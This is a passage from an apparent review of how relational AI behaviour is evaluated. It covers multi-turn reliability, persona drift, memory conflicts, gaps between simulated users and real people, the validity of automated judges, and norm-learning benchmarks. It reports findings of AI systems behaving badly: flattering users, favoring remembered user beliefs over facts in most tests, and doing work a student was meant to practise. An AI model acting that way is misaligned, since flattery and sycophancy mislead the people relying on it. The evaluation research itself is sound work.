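To divide this loss into two parts, Laban and colleagues took the scores S₁ to S_N from N runs of the same instruction, each between 0 and 100, and calculated

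average performance: P = (S₁ + … + S_N) / N

aptitude: A = 90th percentile of the scores

unreliability: U = 90th percentile − 10th percentile

Aptitude is how well the model does when a run goes well, and unreliability is how much the runs differ. Suppose a model's summaries usually score between 80 and 90 when it gets the whole instruction at once. If they score between 50 and 60 when the instruction is spread over several turns, its aptitude has fallen. If they instead score between 30 and 90, its aptitude is unchanged and its unreliability has risen from 10 to 60.

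Over several turns, aptitude fell by an average of 16%, while unreliability rose by 112%. A model's good and bad runs on the same instruction differed by about 50 points on average. Laban and colleagues conclude that the models mostly became less reliable rather than less able.

This division is less informative than it looks for the four tasks scored pass or fail. With ten runs and the usual way of calculating percentiles, a model that passes eight times and a model that passes twice both have an aptitude of 100 and an unreliability of 100. These scores show that a model can sometimes solve a problem, but readers need the average to know how often.

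Laban and colleagues traced the failures to premature answers, long replies full of assumptions, and too much weight on the first and last turns. The two reasoning models they tested, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the others. Reminders helped somewhat. Across four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 59.1% over several turns, 65.3% when the user repeated all the earlier facts at every turn, and 76.6% when the user restated everything in one final message. It scored 90.9% when it received the same facts in a single list with no conversation before it, so the earlier exchange seems to have lowered its score even when the user restated all the facts.

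These models date from early 2025 or before, so the 39% loss describes older systems. *Found in Conversation* (2026) describes a training method that reduces the problem. It teaches models to wait until they have enough information, and it uses their own answers to instructions given in full as examples for the final turn. For Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that Laban and colleagues had also tested, accuracy over several turns rose from 44.7% to between 70% and 72%. This suggests that training can remove part of the failure, but it does not establish how often the leading models of 2026 still fail in this way.

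The test also doesn't reward good conduct. A model that guesses wrong four times before finding the answer gets the same score as one that asks a sensible question and answers correctly on its first try.

### Recorded conversations and stable personas

Replaying real conversations gives evaluators realistic messages without a live user. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) had each model reply to every user message in a real conversation, given the conversation up to that point. An automated judge then checked the replies for problems such as flattery. Because the user's messages were fixed, a model that flattered the user on the second turn never had to respond to the user's reaction.

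Among 16 models, Grok 4.7 had the lowest violation rate, at 20.1% of checks, followed by GPT-6 Astra at 24.0%. The evaluators also ranked 15 of the models on opening turns alone, and this ranking had a correlation of 0.73 with the ranking from the longer conversations, where 1 would mean that they were identical. Opening turns were a fairly good guide to most models but were misleading for Claude Opus 4.7, which fell from fifth place to 11th in the longer conversations, and Claude Opus 4.6, which fell from sixth to 14th.

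Other tests examine whether a model keeps to a persona, the character or manner a developer assigns it. In *Persistent Personas?*, Hedderich, Modarressi and colleagues ran dialogues of more than 100 rounds with seven models. The models kept to their personas less well as the dialogues went on, especially in goal-oriented conversations, where they also had to follow instructions.

*ContextEcho* (2026) covers the same problem in recorded coding sessions. The researchers inserted a short exchange that reminded the model of its identity and demonstrated the required format, which raised compliance on four other strict formats by 8.1 percentage points. A placebo exchange with the same structure but no persona content worked at least as well. Without the placebo, the researchers might have credited the improvement to the identity reminder.

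Staying in character is only part of continuity for an AI companion, which a user may talk to every day for months. Venkit and colleagues built ANCHOR (2026) to test whether companions stay consistent over a long relationship. *RealCompanion* (Behnam, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a study of real companion conversations, classes ANCHOR among the benchmarks with generated dialogues and test questions written by researchers. A companion's replies therefore probably have little influence on what the evaluators ask it.

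ANCHOR covers 2,008 conversations and 27 personas. Trajectory accuracy, a recall score separate from how well the companion enacts its persona, was 44.4%. Behnam and colleagues report that recall of the user's state was near chance under all three memory configurations they tested. A companion could therefore have the right tone and still be wrong about what its user had been going through.

*Identity Is More Than Recall* (2026) similarly divides an agent's knowledge of itself into recall, composition, and enactment. Recall means retrieving a single fact about its identity, composition means combining several, and enactment means applying its values to a new decision. An agent can succeed at one and fail at the next. For example, it might correctly report that it values caution and then recommend a risky investment.

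Personality questionnaires have the same limitation. *Do AI Personas Grow?* (2026) gave a 44-item questionnaire to 100 personas on eight models, before and after imaginary life events. Repeating the questionnaire without an event changed the scores by an average of only 0.025 to 0.080 points, and every model's scores changed by more than this after events. The questionnaire was therefore fairly reliable, but a separate test was needed to check whether the changes appeared in the personas' choices.

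A single stability score can hide these distinctions. Suppose that after 100 sessions, companion A repeats its earlier answers to 95% of questionnaire items, stays in character in 80% of its replies, and answers 45% of questions about past events correctly. Companion B's figures are 60%, 80% and 80%. Both average 73%, but a user who mentioned a death in the family last month would probably find A much worse, because A is more likely to have forgotten it.

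When a companion model's questionnaire answers disagree with its scores for each turn, the evaluator should report the two separately, because averaging them hides the disagreement. The turn-level scores are the better guide to how the companion will treat its user, because they record what it does rather than how it describes itself.

### Preferences that change

People's preferences also change over time, and they don't always say so. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who enjoys Socratic discussion, in which the assistant mostly asks questions. She then becomes a chief executive and comes to prefer direct advice, but she mentions only the new job. If the assistant keeps answering with questions, it has remembered what she said but has not worked out what she wants now.

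The researchers decide on a simulated user's preferences and how they change, and language models then write a matching six-month conversation history, which averages about 4,300 turns. The tested model reads the history and must choose the best of five replies to a final message. When a preference has changed, one of the wrong replies usually fits the old preference. The history is complete before the test begins, so the tested model's behavior does not affect it.

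The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, chose correctly on 52.8% of 4,245 questions. Ten models scored below the 20% expected from random guessing. This is partly because the researchers kept only questions that five models all answered incorrectly without the history, so the reply that looks best at first sight is usually wrong.

If a model's errors were spread evenly over the four wrong replies, 25% would match the old preference. The average was modestly higher, at 29.2%, and all 25 models were above 25%. The models were also 2.7 percentage points less accurate on changed preferences than on unchanged ones. Familiarity may explain some of the extra matches, because the old preference is the only wrong option certain to have appeared in the history.

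The size of the effect depends heavily on the choice of questions. When the researchers relaxed their filter to admit easier questions, 54.3% of errors matched the old preference. HorizonBench gives good evidence that models lean towards outdated preferences, but it doesn't give a dependable estimate of how strongly they do.

A smaller experiment, with 200 questions, gives better evidence of the cause. With the full history, GPT-6 Astra scored 28.5% and Gemini 4 Argon scored 63.5%. With only the relevant conversations, they scored 27.0% and 58.0%, so a shorter history didn't help. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the change, so that the models didn't have to infer it, raised these scores by 22 and 11 points.

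This also explains why ordinary search methods didn't help. They retrieve passages that resemble the current question, but a conversation about a promotion may bear little resemblance to a question about whether it is better to be respected or liked. On the questions about changed preferences, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 52.1% with the full history and between 40% and 43% when search methods selected the passages.

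People could usually infer the intended change. At least two of three annotators chose the intended new preference on 86.7% of 60 questions when given the old preference and the conversation about the life event. On the other questions, a model might be marked wrong for a reasonable inference.

Li and colleagues also surveyed 160 people over 13 weeks about events they had planned and the preferences those events might affect. They counted an event as changing someone's preferences if two to five of six related ratings moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. Only 17.5% of 470 events met this criterion, so an assistant that revised its assumptions about the user's preferences after every major event would often be wrong. A thoughtful human assistant might ask the new chief executive whether she still wanted to talk things through or would now prefer a recommendation, but HorizonBench's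 multiple-choice format gives no credit for asking.

Models may fail less often when the relevant facts are explicit. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash all the evidence it needed to answer 306 questions from LongMemEval, an earlier memory benchmark. The model got 36 wrong. Automated judges attributed 16 of those errors (about 5% of all the questions) to losing track of the current state of affairs. Human annotators tended to attribute fewer errors to this cause.

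### Memories that conflict

Assistants have to relate memories to each other in more ways than updating a preference. *SubtleMemory* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tests whether they can combine related memories, tell them apart, or recognize that they conflict.

Suppose a user asks for help decorating her apartment. In earlier sessions she said she likes pale wood and dislikes clutter. These memories are complementary, so the assistant should use both. She also said she wants plain walls in the bedroom and bright ones in the studio. The relation between these memories is nuanced, and the assistant has to match each preference to its room. Finally, she said once that she wanted carpets and once that she didn't, and nothing indicates which still holds. These memories are contradictory, and the assistant should recognize the conflict instead of silently choosing one.

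The researchers started with facts from existing datasets, used language models to create related versions, and placed these in separate generated conversations. Each of the ten histories contains about 236 sessions that hold memories. The researchers fed each history into a memory system in chronological order, then asked a total of 1,522 questions. An automated judge graded the answers. The tested system could not influence the histories.

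The table gives results for OpenClaw, an AI agent, with its own memory and with an added memory program, Mem0. GPT-5.4 wrote the answers in each case. For the last column, the researchers gave it the relevant sessions directly instead of using the memory system.

| Correct answers, by relation between memories | OpenClaw | OpenClaw with Mem0 | Relevant sessions supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complementary | 59.6% | 66.5% | 82.8% |
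| Nuanced | 81.6% | 85.8% | 94.6% |
| Contradictory | 25.5% | 45.6% | 68.7% |
| All | 62.5% | 71.3% | 85.4% |

OpenClaw with Mem0 had the highest overall score of the 11 systems that Wang and colleagues tested. Supplying the right sessions raised the score by 14 points, which is roughly how much imperfect storage and search had lowered it. The model still answered about 15% of questions incorrectly when it had the relevant conversations.

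Contradictions were the hardest by a wide margin. Even when given the right sessions, GPT-5.4 mishandled almost a third of the contradictions, and the weaker gpt-oss-120b mishandled more than half. This matters for a relational measure because an assistant has to notice that its user has said two incompatible things before it can ask her which one she means.

Assistants can also overuse what they remember. *PersistBench* (2026) tests 18 models for two such errors. In cross-domain leakage, a model brings a memory into a subject where it doesn't belong, such as using someone's educational history in an answer about their health. The median failure rate was 53%. In memory-induced sycophancy, a model favors the user's remembered beliefs over the facts. Most models failed more than 90% of these tests. A continuity score that only counted how often an assistant used its memories would increase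 with both errors.

### A simulated user who pushes back

*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulated user that adapts to the system, which can show how the system behaves when its user objects to a reply. A generated history can't show this. In one example, a learner is deciding between a design course and a programming course and asks the model to choose. The simulated user presses for a direct recommendation and may bring up an approaching enrollment deadline on the third turn. The evaluators check whether the model still invites the learner to weigh the options.

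ImpactBench has 809 metrics, drawn from 26 benchmarks. Of these, 460 describe desirable behavior, such as encouraging users to reflect on their own reasoning, and 349 describe undesirable behavior, such as making value judgments on the user's behalf. Each metric has three scenarios, and each scenario has a teenage and an adult version. Testing ten models on every version produces 48,540 conversations. An automated judge decides whether the behavior described by the metric occurred in each conversation.

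Later turns depend more on the system's conduct than they do in the other designs, but planned moves such as the deadline keep the conversations comparable. In a trial, repeated runs of the same scenario differed 6.1% of the time in whether they covered its objectives when the planned moves were used, and 18.9% of the time without them. The conversations last at most six turns, so ImpactBench can test whether a model gives in to pressure within a few minutes but not whether it keeps an agreement made a week earlier.

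The models showed the desirable behavior in 68.7% of evaluations and avoided the undesirable behavior in 53.1%. They did worst on learning and skill development, where the figures were 45.9% and 16.3%. In one case, a simulated university student was writing a psychology paper, and models did the data analysis and interpretation the student was supposed to practice.

The overall figures don't show that models are better at doing good than at avoiding harm, because the two percentages come from different metrics and the scoring rule may favor desirable behaviors. If a behavior has a 15% chance of appearing in any one reply, independently of the others, it has about a 62% chance of appearing at least once in six replies. If one appearance were enough to decide the score, models would pass about 62% of the time on a desirable behavior, but only 38% of the time on avoiding an equally common undesirable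 one. The judge has additional rules for conversations in which a model contradicts itself, so the real scoring is less mechanical, but more turns could still raise scores for desirable behaviors and lower scores for avoiding undesirable ones.

The simulated user also has instructions to look for failures. The researchers' reviewers judged that it applied significant or extreme pressure in 61 of 86 conversations. The 53.1% figure is therefore not an estimate of how often ordinary users encounter undesirable behavior.

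The differences between models are more useful. In an earlier version of the paper, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues reported that the best and worst models were 38.6 points apart on avoiding undesirable behavior but only 15.9 points apart on showing desirable behavior. Someone choosing between these systems would learn more from the avoidance score.

Despite its name, ImpactBench measures how models behave in conversations, not what happens to people afterwards. It covers the model-behavior part of the causal path that Ibrahim and colleagues proposed, and researchers would need to study users to establish the effect on them.

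Two other proposals are at an early stage. REACH-LC, a protocol for long conversations, has little evidence behind it so far. A preprint on relational onboarding covers 36 sessions with four systems, an average of nine per system. If a system failed in three of nine sessions, its true failure rate could plausibly be between about 12% and 65%. Nine sessions per system is too few to rank them, though the results can help researchers choose what to test next.

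### Control without a real partner

The main advantage of these designs is that researchers can change one thing and keep the rest the same. Laban and colleagues could vary when a model received the facts without changing the problem, and Li and colleagues could add a single sentence to the relevant conversations without changing anything else in them. This would be close to impossible with real users, because they can't repeat six months of conversations with only one detail changed.

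The tests are also cheap enough to repeat. Laban and colleagues estimated that their simulations cost about $5,000 in total, or roughly 2.5 cents per conversation. At that price, researchers can run the same conversation ten times to find failures that a single run would miss, and run it again when a new model comes out.

Scripted and simulated conversations can't show how a real partner would react. If an assistant summarizes the wrong report for the charity manager three weeks in a row, she might explain herself more carefully, check every summary, or stop asking for them. Each reaction would change what the assistant had to do next and how well the partnership worked. A recording can't include these reactions, and a simulated user's responses are only a guess at them.

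## How far simulated users and automated judges can be trusted

Researchers can check how good that guess is by giving the same tasks to simulated users and to people. Two teams did this in 2026 with τ-bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent handles customer-service requests. A simulated customer might ask to return an order or change a flight, and the agent has to follow the company's rules while it looks up and updates records. A program then compares the final records with the expected ones.

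### The same tasks with people and with simulated users

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, recruited 451 people to play the customer in 165 tasks and also ran the tasks with 31 simulated customers. The agent, always GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose models that played the customer, up to 77.8%.

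The simulated customers made the agent's job easier. A person might ask for help with a return and give only a first name, while a simulated customer often supplies the full name, email address and order number at once. GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its turns as a customer, compared with 15.3% for people, and 1.0% of its turns were short, compared with 29.0% for people. It switched to a different approach in 19.1% of turns, more than twice as often as people did. People were more likely to blame the agent. These percentages are approximate because they come from matching words and phrases.

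More capable models were not reliably better at playing customers. On a 0–100 index of similarity to people, the best simulated customer scored 76.0, while groups of people compared with each other scored 92.7. Success rates were lower with four models trained specifically to imitate users or human conversation than with human customers, but Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' trouble following the role instructions, so a harder simulated customer is not always more realistic.

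A simulated customer who states everything clearly and never loses patience is a bigger problem for a relational measure than for a task benchmark. Such a customer leaves few misunderstandings to repair, so the test provides little evidence of how well the system repairs them.

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-4o's success rate as the agent on 115 retail tasks depended on which model played the customer. The rate was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Two laboratories using different simulated customers could therefore report scores about nine points apart for the same agent.

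They then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for 18 of the tasks. They chose three tasks at each of six levels of difficulty, according to whether the agent had succeeded in none, one, two, three, four or all of five runs with a simulated customer. This choice fixes the average simulated success rate at 50%. With US participants the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time, which looks close, but the average hides gaps in opposite directions. Seshadri and colleagues measured these with an expected calibration error:

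ECE = Σᵢ wᵢ |hᵢ − uᵢ|

Here hᵢ is the success rate with people at difficulty level i, uᵢ is the rate with simulated customers, and wᵢ is the share of the human conversations at that level. The result was 15.1 percentage points. On tasks where the agent had always failed with a simulated customer, it succeeded with people 30.8% of the time. On tasks where it had succeeded in three of five simulated runs, it succeeded with people only 39.0% of the time.

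The gap on the hardest tasks is probably exaggerated. A task with a true success rate of 30% will fail five times in a row about one time in six, so some of these tasks would have looked easier if the researchers had run the simulation again. The same effect can't explain the drop from 60% to 39%, because repeated runs would tend to move the 60% tasks up towards the simulated average of about 68%.

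Conversations with simulated customers also failed for different reasons than conversations with people. The researchers examined 45 failures with each type of customer. They blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the failures with simulated customers and 24.5% of those with people, and the customer alone for 40.0% and 62.2%, respectively. A developer who saw only the simulated failures might work on the agent's execution and neglect customers who forget part of their request. A relational measure might also count some of the failures blamed on people against the agent, since a good partner would notice a vague request and ask about it.

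Simulated customers represented some groups worse than others. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with White speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The calibration error was 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 points for the second. Differences between countries were not statistically significant.

### When the treatment changes the simulated user

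A simulated user that is too polite could still be useful for comparing two systems, as long as both faced the same user. Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Illusion of Intervention* that they often do not.

In one of their examples, an evaluator compares two AI health coaches using a simulated user described only as a 30-year-old man. One coach discusses exercise in technical terms and the other in general terms. In the text that language models learn from, serious athletes are more likely than other people to have technical conversations about training. To continue each conversation plausibly, the model simulating the user may start to write as a serious athlete with the first coach and as someone who seldom exercises with the second. The evaluator would then be comparing the coaches on different users, despite having given the same description for both.

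In a randomized experiment with people, the coach can't change who the participants were beforehand. Let a be the coach, L the facts in the prompt, x a full description of the user, and Y the outcome, such as satisfaction. The average outcome in the real experiment is

Σₓ E[Y | a, x, L] · P(x | L)

and in the simulated experiment it is

Σₓ E[Y | a, x, L] · P(x | a, L).

The only difference is the a in the last term, which lets the mix of users depend on the coach. The simulated experiment therefore resembles an observational study in which people choose their own coach, so the two groups differ from the start.

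Suppose, with invented numbers, that athletes rate both coaches 5 out of 10 and casual exercisers rate both 8, so neither coach is better. If the technical coach turns 70% of the simulated users into athletes, its average rating is 5.9. If the other coach turns only 30% into athletes, its average is 7.1. The experiment would show a 1.2-point difference that would not exist with real users.

The same thing could happen with a measure of cooperation. An assistant that checks every detail with the user might lead the model simulating that user to play a meticulous manager who likes being consulted, which would raise the assistant's rating.

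Lin and colleagues diagnose the problem with negative control outcomes, which are facts about the user that the treatment should not affect. An evaluator can ask the simulated user in each arm about his race or citizenship, for example, and compare the answers. The total variation distance summarizes the difference:

TVD = ½ Σ_z |P(z | a = 1, L) − P(z | a = 0, L)|

where z runs over the possible answers. If the question in the coaching example were whether the user had trained seriously before the conversation, the shares of 70% and 30% would give a TVD of 0.4. Chance alone keeps the figure above zero in small samples, so an evaluator has to compare it with the value that chance would produce.

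The proposed remedy is to describe the simulated user in more detail. The evaluator asks the simulated users in both arms for more background, picks one answer at random, adds it to the prompt for both arms, and restarts the experiment. The evaluator repeats this until the control answers are similar enough.

The method was tested on opinion surveys with a leading statement before the question, and on conversations in which an agent praised or criticized a book or film. Most models drifted at first. Adding general facts such as income and education sometimes made the drift worse, while adding answers to questions about the specific topic usually reduced it. This worked for many models but had little effect on GPT-OSS-20B in the conversations.

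The estimated treatment effects changed over the first few rounds and then settled. This is a good sign, but the final estimate could still be wrong, because the simulated users may still differ in ways that no control question covers. A control question can also be too weakly related to the outcome to reveal the drift that matters.

### Drift within a long conversation

A simulated user can also change during a conversation regardless of which system it is talking to. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment by Li and co-authors in which LLaMA-2-70B, an older model, moved significantly away from its assigned persona within eight rounds of talking to itself. According to *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026), one suggested cause is attention decay, in which the role instructions at the start have less influence on each new message as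 the conversation grows. Models then tend to return to their usual manner. An impatient simulated customer might become friendly by the twentieth turn, and the evaluator might wrongly credit the agent with calming her down.

*SPASM* (2026) measures drift by asking the simulated user the same questions about its concerns, emotions and motivations at set turns. Software converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculates

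Driftₜ = d_cos(emb(rₜ), emb(r₀))

where r₀ is the baseline answer, rₜ is the answer at turn t, and the cosine distance d_cos grows as the meanings diverge. Some change is realistic, since a worried customer should become less worried once she has her refund. Her reason for wanting the refund should stay the same, so it makes a better check.

Fine-tuning can help simulated speakers stay consistent over a long conversation. *Point of Order* (2025) simulated long civic discussions and measured speaker attribution accuracy, which reflects how recognizable each speaker is. Between early and late turns, this accuracy changed by an average of 0.128 for models that had only a written persona and 0.080 for fine-tuned models. Fine-tuning improved 12 of 18 comparisons. The fine-tuned speakers often became more recognizable over time, so a change in accuracy does not always mean that a persona is fading.

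### Whether a judge's verdict moves for the right reason

Even a perfect simulated user only produces a transcript, which an automated judge then scores in most large tests. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose that a valid judge's verdict should change when, and only when, an edit changes the property being judged.

Suppose an automated judge has to decide whether an assistant kept an agreed rule that the charity manager must approve every email to a donor. The original record reads, "The assistant showed the manager the email, got her approval and sent it to the donor." If an evaluator changes only the wording, to "After showing the manager the email and getting her approval, the assistant sent it to the donor", the verdict should still be "kept". If the evaluator replaces the approval with a delay, so that the record reads, "The assistant showed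 the manager the email, waited an hour and sent it to the donor", the verdict should change to "broken".

Over many such edits, the judge's validity profile is the pair (S, R), where

S = the share of property-preserving edits after which the verdict stays the same

R = the share of property-changing edits after which the verdict changes.

| Invented judge | S, from 100 wording edits | R, from 100 rule-breaking edits |
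|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| B | 0.95 | 0.32 |
| C, which always answers "kept" | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| D | 0.50 | 0.90 |

In a test that used only wording edits, A and B would tie and C would rank first. D's high R means little, because its verdict also changes half the time when nothing important has changed. Averaging the two numbers would not solve this, because C would get 0.5, and so would a judge that changed its verdict after every edit.

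A low R also makes systems look more alike. If one assistant breaks the rule in 20% of conversations and another in 10%, a judge that catches 32% of breaches and raises no false alarms will report rates of 6.4% and 3.2%, which shrinks the gap from 10 points to about 3.

Chen and colleagues tested seven judges on whether a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence. Three human annotators decided which edits should change the verdict, because using a language model would have meant testing models against models. Each judge gave a graded score, and Chen and colleagues chose the cut-off themselves so that they could compare all seven with S at 0.90 or above. On average, S was 0.945 and R was 0.319. The most sensitive judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, had an R of 0.561.

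The judges caught 44.5% of edits that strengthened a quantifier, such as changing "some" to "all", but only 21.0% of those that removed a hedge such as "may". A relational judge with the same weakness could miss an assistant that overstates its certainty. But the seven judges were mostly small, inexpensive models, and their R may differ between broken agreements and scientific claims.

High agreement with existing labels does not rule out this failure. Chen and colleagues tested simple predictors that could use only surface features, such as length and punctuation, on four public sets of paired answers. The predictors matched 55% to 67% of the labels, compared with 50% for guessing.

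### Consistent scores and expert scores

An automated judge can also give a session much the same score each time and still disagree with experts. *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (Kiuchi, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026) studied 18 Japanese-language counseling sessions in which language models played both counselor and client. Fifteen counseling experts rated the sessions from 1 to 5 on overall quality and four specific skills. Four automated judges scored every session three times.

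Run-to-run reliability ranged from .33 to .96, depending on the judge and the skill. These figures are intraclass correlations, roughly the share of the variation in scores that reflects differences between sessions rather than between runs. On empathy, reliability was .84 or above for all four judges, yet Claude Fable 5 scored the sessions an average of 0.62 points higher than the experts did.

All four judges also gave higher overall scores than the experts. The table shows that the gap was not constant for each judge, so subtracting a fixed amount would not correct it. In both columns the counselor was GPT-4-turbo, with minimal instructions in one and a structured procedure in the other.

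| Average overall quality, 1–5 | Minimal instructions | Structured procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Expert panel | 2.39 | 3.22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.61 | 4.14 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 4.72 | 4.92 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.03 | 3.97 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 4.44 | 3.97 |

The experts clearly preferred the structured counselor, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 preferred the other one, and Claude Opus 4.8 rated the two about equally. A developer who relied on GPT-5.5 would have chosen the counselor the experts thought was worse.

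The expert panel is an imperfect standard. Reliability for a single expert was only .20 to .26 on most scales, though averaging over the panel raised it to about .8. For "softening sustain talk" (responding well to a client's arguments against changing), reliability was .03 for one expert and .30 for the average. This was partly because the simulated clients were, according to the experts, compliant and rarely resistant. If a client never argues against change, neither an expert nor an automated judge can tell how well the counselor would have responded.

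Judges can be too generous in customer service as well. Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 gave the agent much higher ratings for human-likeness than people who had talked to it did, but was slightly stricter about whether it had completed the task. Participants also thought the agent had succeeded in 70.6% of the conversations that a record-checking program marked as failures. They may sometimes have been wrong, since a customer can't see whether the agent changed the right record.

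### Agreement beyond chance

For ImpactBench, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues report that the majority of expert reviewers agreed with the automated judge in 83.3% of reviewed cases, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.667. Kappa corrects for the agreement that two raters would reach by chance, given how often each uses each verdict:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. The published figures imply a pₑ of about 0.5, so the judge achieved about two-thirds of the possible improvement over chance.

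The correction for chance agreement matters most when one verdict is much more common than the other. If experts find that an assistant kept a rule in 90 of 100 conversations, a judge that always answers "kept" will agree with them 90% of the time. The agreement expected by chance (pₑ) is also 90%, so the judge's kappa is zero.

The ImpactBench judge was also inconsistent. Across three runs on the same 240 conversations, pairs of runs agreed 88.3% of the time. Some of its disagreement with experts may therefore come from this inconsistency. Evaluators can reduce it by running the judge several times and taking the majority verdict, but this won't correct mistakes the judge makes every time.

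### What simulation is good for, and how to check it

The case for simulated users and automated judges is largely practical, since they are cheap to run and repeat and allow testing before release. A developer can use a simulated distressed teenager to find out whether an unfinished companion chatbot encourages users to withdraw from their friends, without exposing real teenagers to it. A single clear transcript of that behavior is enough to justify fixing it, even if it can't show how common the problem would be.

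Comparisons between systems can also be right even when the individual scores are not. If a simulated user raises every agent's success rate by ten points, the ranking stays the same. But the ranking can be wrong if the error differs between systems, as with the drifting users in the coaching example and the judges that reversed the experts' preference.

Zhou and colleagues therefore recommend comparing agents broadly in simulation, then having people complete a smaller set of tasks that covers each domain and a range of difficulty. Evaluators should report whether the agents rank in the same order with people as in simulation. But a small human study can confirm only large differences. Evaluators need about 85 conversations per agent to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 75% and 55%, and about 1,250 if the rates are 75% and 70%.

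Using several models to simulate users shows whether a result depends on one of them, though they may all be too polite. Reading transcripts for realism can miss this too. ImpactBench's reviewers rated 81.4% of 86 simulated conversations as somewhat or very realistic, but a reviewer judging one conversation at a time can't tell that polite customers appear three times as often as they should.

Rewriting the simulated user's instructions is an uncertain fix. Seshadri and colleagues found that limiting politeness reduced the calibration gap for some groups. Zhou and colleagues wrote a prompt based on their findings and tried it on 50 tasks. Some behaviors became more human, but the overall similarity index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. They advise using one set of human conversations to improve a simulated user and a separate set to test it.

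Judges can be checked in an equivalent way, using a set of paired edits for each property. People decide which edits should change the verdict. An evaluator scoring both kept agreements and empathy needs to validate the judge on each, because Claude Opus 4.8 nearly matched the counseling experts' ratings of partnership but rated overall quality more than a point too high.

Both comparisons with τ-bench covered single conversations in which paid participants played a customer, so they can't show whether a simulated manager would react like a real one in the tenth week of working with the same assistant. To check that, evaluators would need records of real people who had worked with an assistant for ten weeks.

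## Tests of norm-following and cooperation with artificial partners

Evaluators can test some relational abilities, such as working out a group's unstated rules or sharing work with a colleague, by using artificial partners whose behavior they control. These partners don't need to imitate people convincingly. The tests score cooperation separately from task completion, so a system can finish its own task and still score badly on cooperation.

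### How groups signal their rules

Gillian Hadfield, an economist and legal scholar, sets out much of the theory in her talk *Alignment is social* (2025). On her account, human groups depend on shared judgments about which acts are acceptable, and members enforce these judgments through criticism or exclusion. The rules differ between groups, change over time and leave many cases open, so a developer can't simply train a system on a list of them. Hadfield claims that a person placed in any human community could work out its norms by watching. She calls this ability normative competence and wants AI systems to have it.

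Hadfield advises paying attention to what a group punishes as well as what its members do. Suppose people in an office usually drink coffee at eleven and wash their own cups. A newcomer who looks only at what people usually do might conclude that both are rules. If one colleague drinks tea and nobody minds, while another leaves a dirty cup and gets a sharp note, the newcomer can tell that only washing up is a norm.

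Early work studied collective behavior and sanctions separately as evidence of norms. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024), agents inferred norms from collective behavior, and the experiments did not examine the role of sanctions. *Normative Modules* (2024) gave an agent a component that directed its attention to sanctions. As the group around it grew, the agent learned to ignore a source of rules that the group didn't treat as authoritative.

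### Knowing a norm when asked

Language models can already predict many familiar norms. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025) bases the claim in its title on comparing each person's errors with a model's on the same scenarios.

Kostiuk, Enevoldsen and colleagues (2026), in *Naturalistic measure of social norms alignment*, asked for advice in the models' own words. The researchers, at Aarhus University, collected 3,023 dilemmas from a Danish radio program on which a panel, usually of three guests, advises listeners. They used language models to extract the actions that the panel and each tested model recommended or advised against, and to match equivalent actions. They then calculated

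stated agreement = A / (M + P)

explicit agreement = A / (A + C)

where M and P are the numbers of actions that the model and the panel mentioned, A is the number of matched pairs on which they agreed, and C is the number on which they disagreed. If a model mentions six actions and the panel four, and they agree on two matched pairs and disagree on one, stated agreement is 0.20 and explicit agreement is 0.67.

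Mistral Small 3.2, a fairly small model, had the highest average of the two measures, at 0.568, compared with 0.521 for GPT-5. These averages are not percentages of correct advice, because even two people who gave identical lists would average 0.75, with a stated agreement of 0.5, if each action matched only the same action in the other list. The radio guests may also have avoided unpopular opinions on air.

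The study measures models' advice but not their conduct. A model could give excellent advice about respecting a colleague's wishes and still email a charity's donors without a manager's approval.

### Keeping an unstated norm in NormGym

*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can discover a norm and follow it while doing something else. Its simulated cafés, banks and libraries are grids on which six to ten agents move one cell at a time. The tested model controls one agent, the newcomer, which has two goals, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving.

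The newcomer isn't told the community's norm. The 50 possible norms are arbitrary, so models are unlikely to know them from training, and they fall into four families:

- Access norms restrict where agents may go. For example, everyone must leave through the left door.
- Procedure norms restrict how or when an agent may act, such as by allowing movement only on even-numbered turns.
- Coordination norms depend on what other agents are doing. All of them concern the shape of a queue, which might have to zigzag away from the counter.
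- Allocation norms govern shared resources. One assigns agents to seating areas by the color of their shirts.

Nothing physically prevents a violation. An agent that uses the wrong door still gets out, but a red X visible to everyone marks it for one step. An agent earns 10 points for each completed goal and loses 20 for each violation, so one violation cancels the reward for the whole task.

Simple route-planning programs control the other agents. Most follow the norm because their programs give forbidden moves an infinite penalty. During the learning phase, one agent's program lacks the norm and takes the shortest route, so the newcomer can see the community sanction another agent. The newcomer spends 200 steps in the café and keeps a written statement of what it believes the norm is. Li and colleagues then keep that belief unchanged and run new episodes, some in the café and some in an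 unfamiliar layout. The shortest route always breaks the norm in these episodes, so a newcomer that ignores the norm can't comply by luck.

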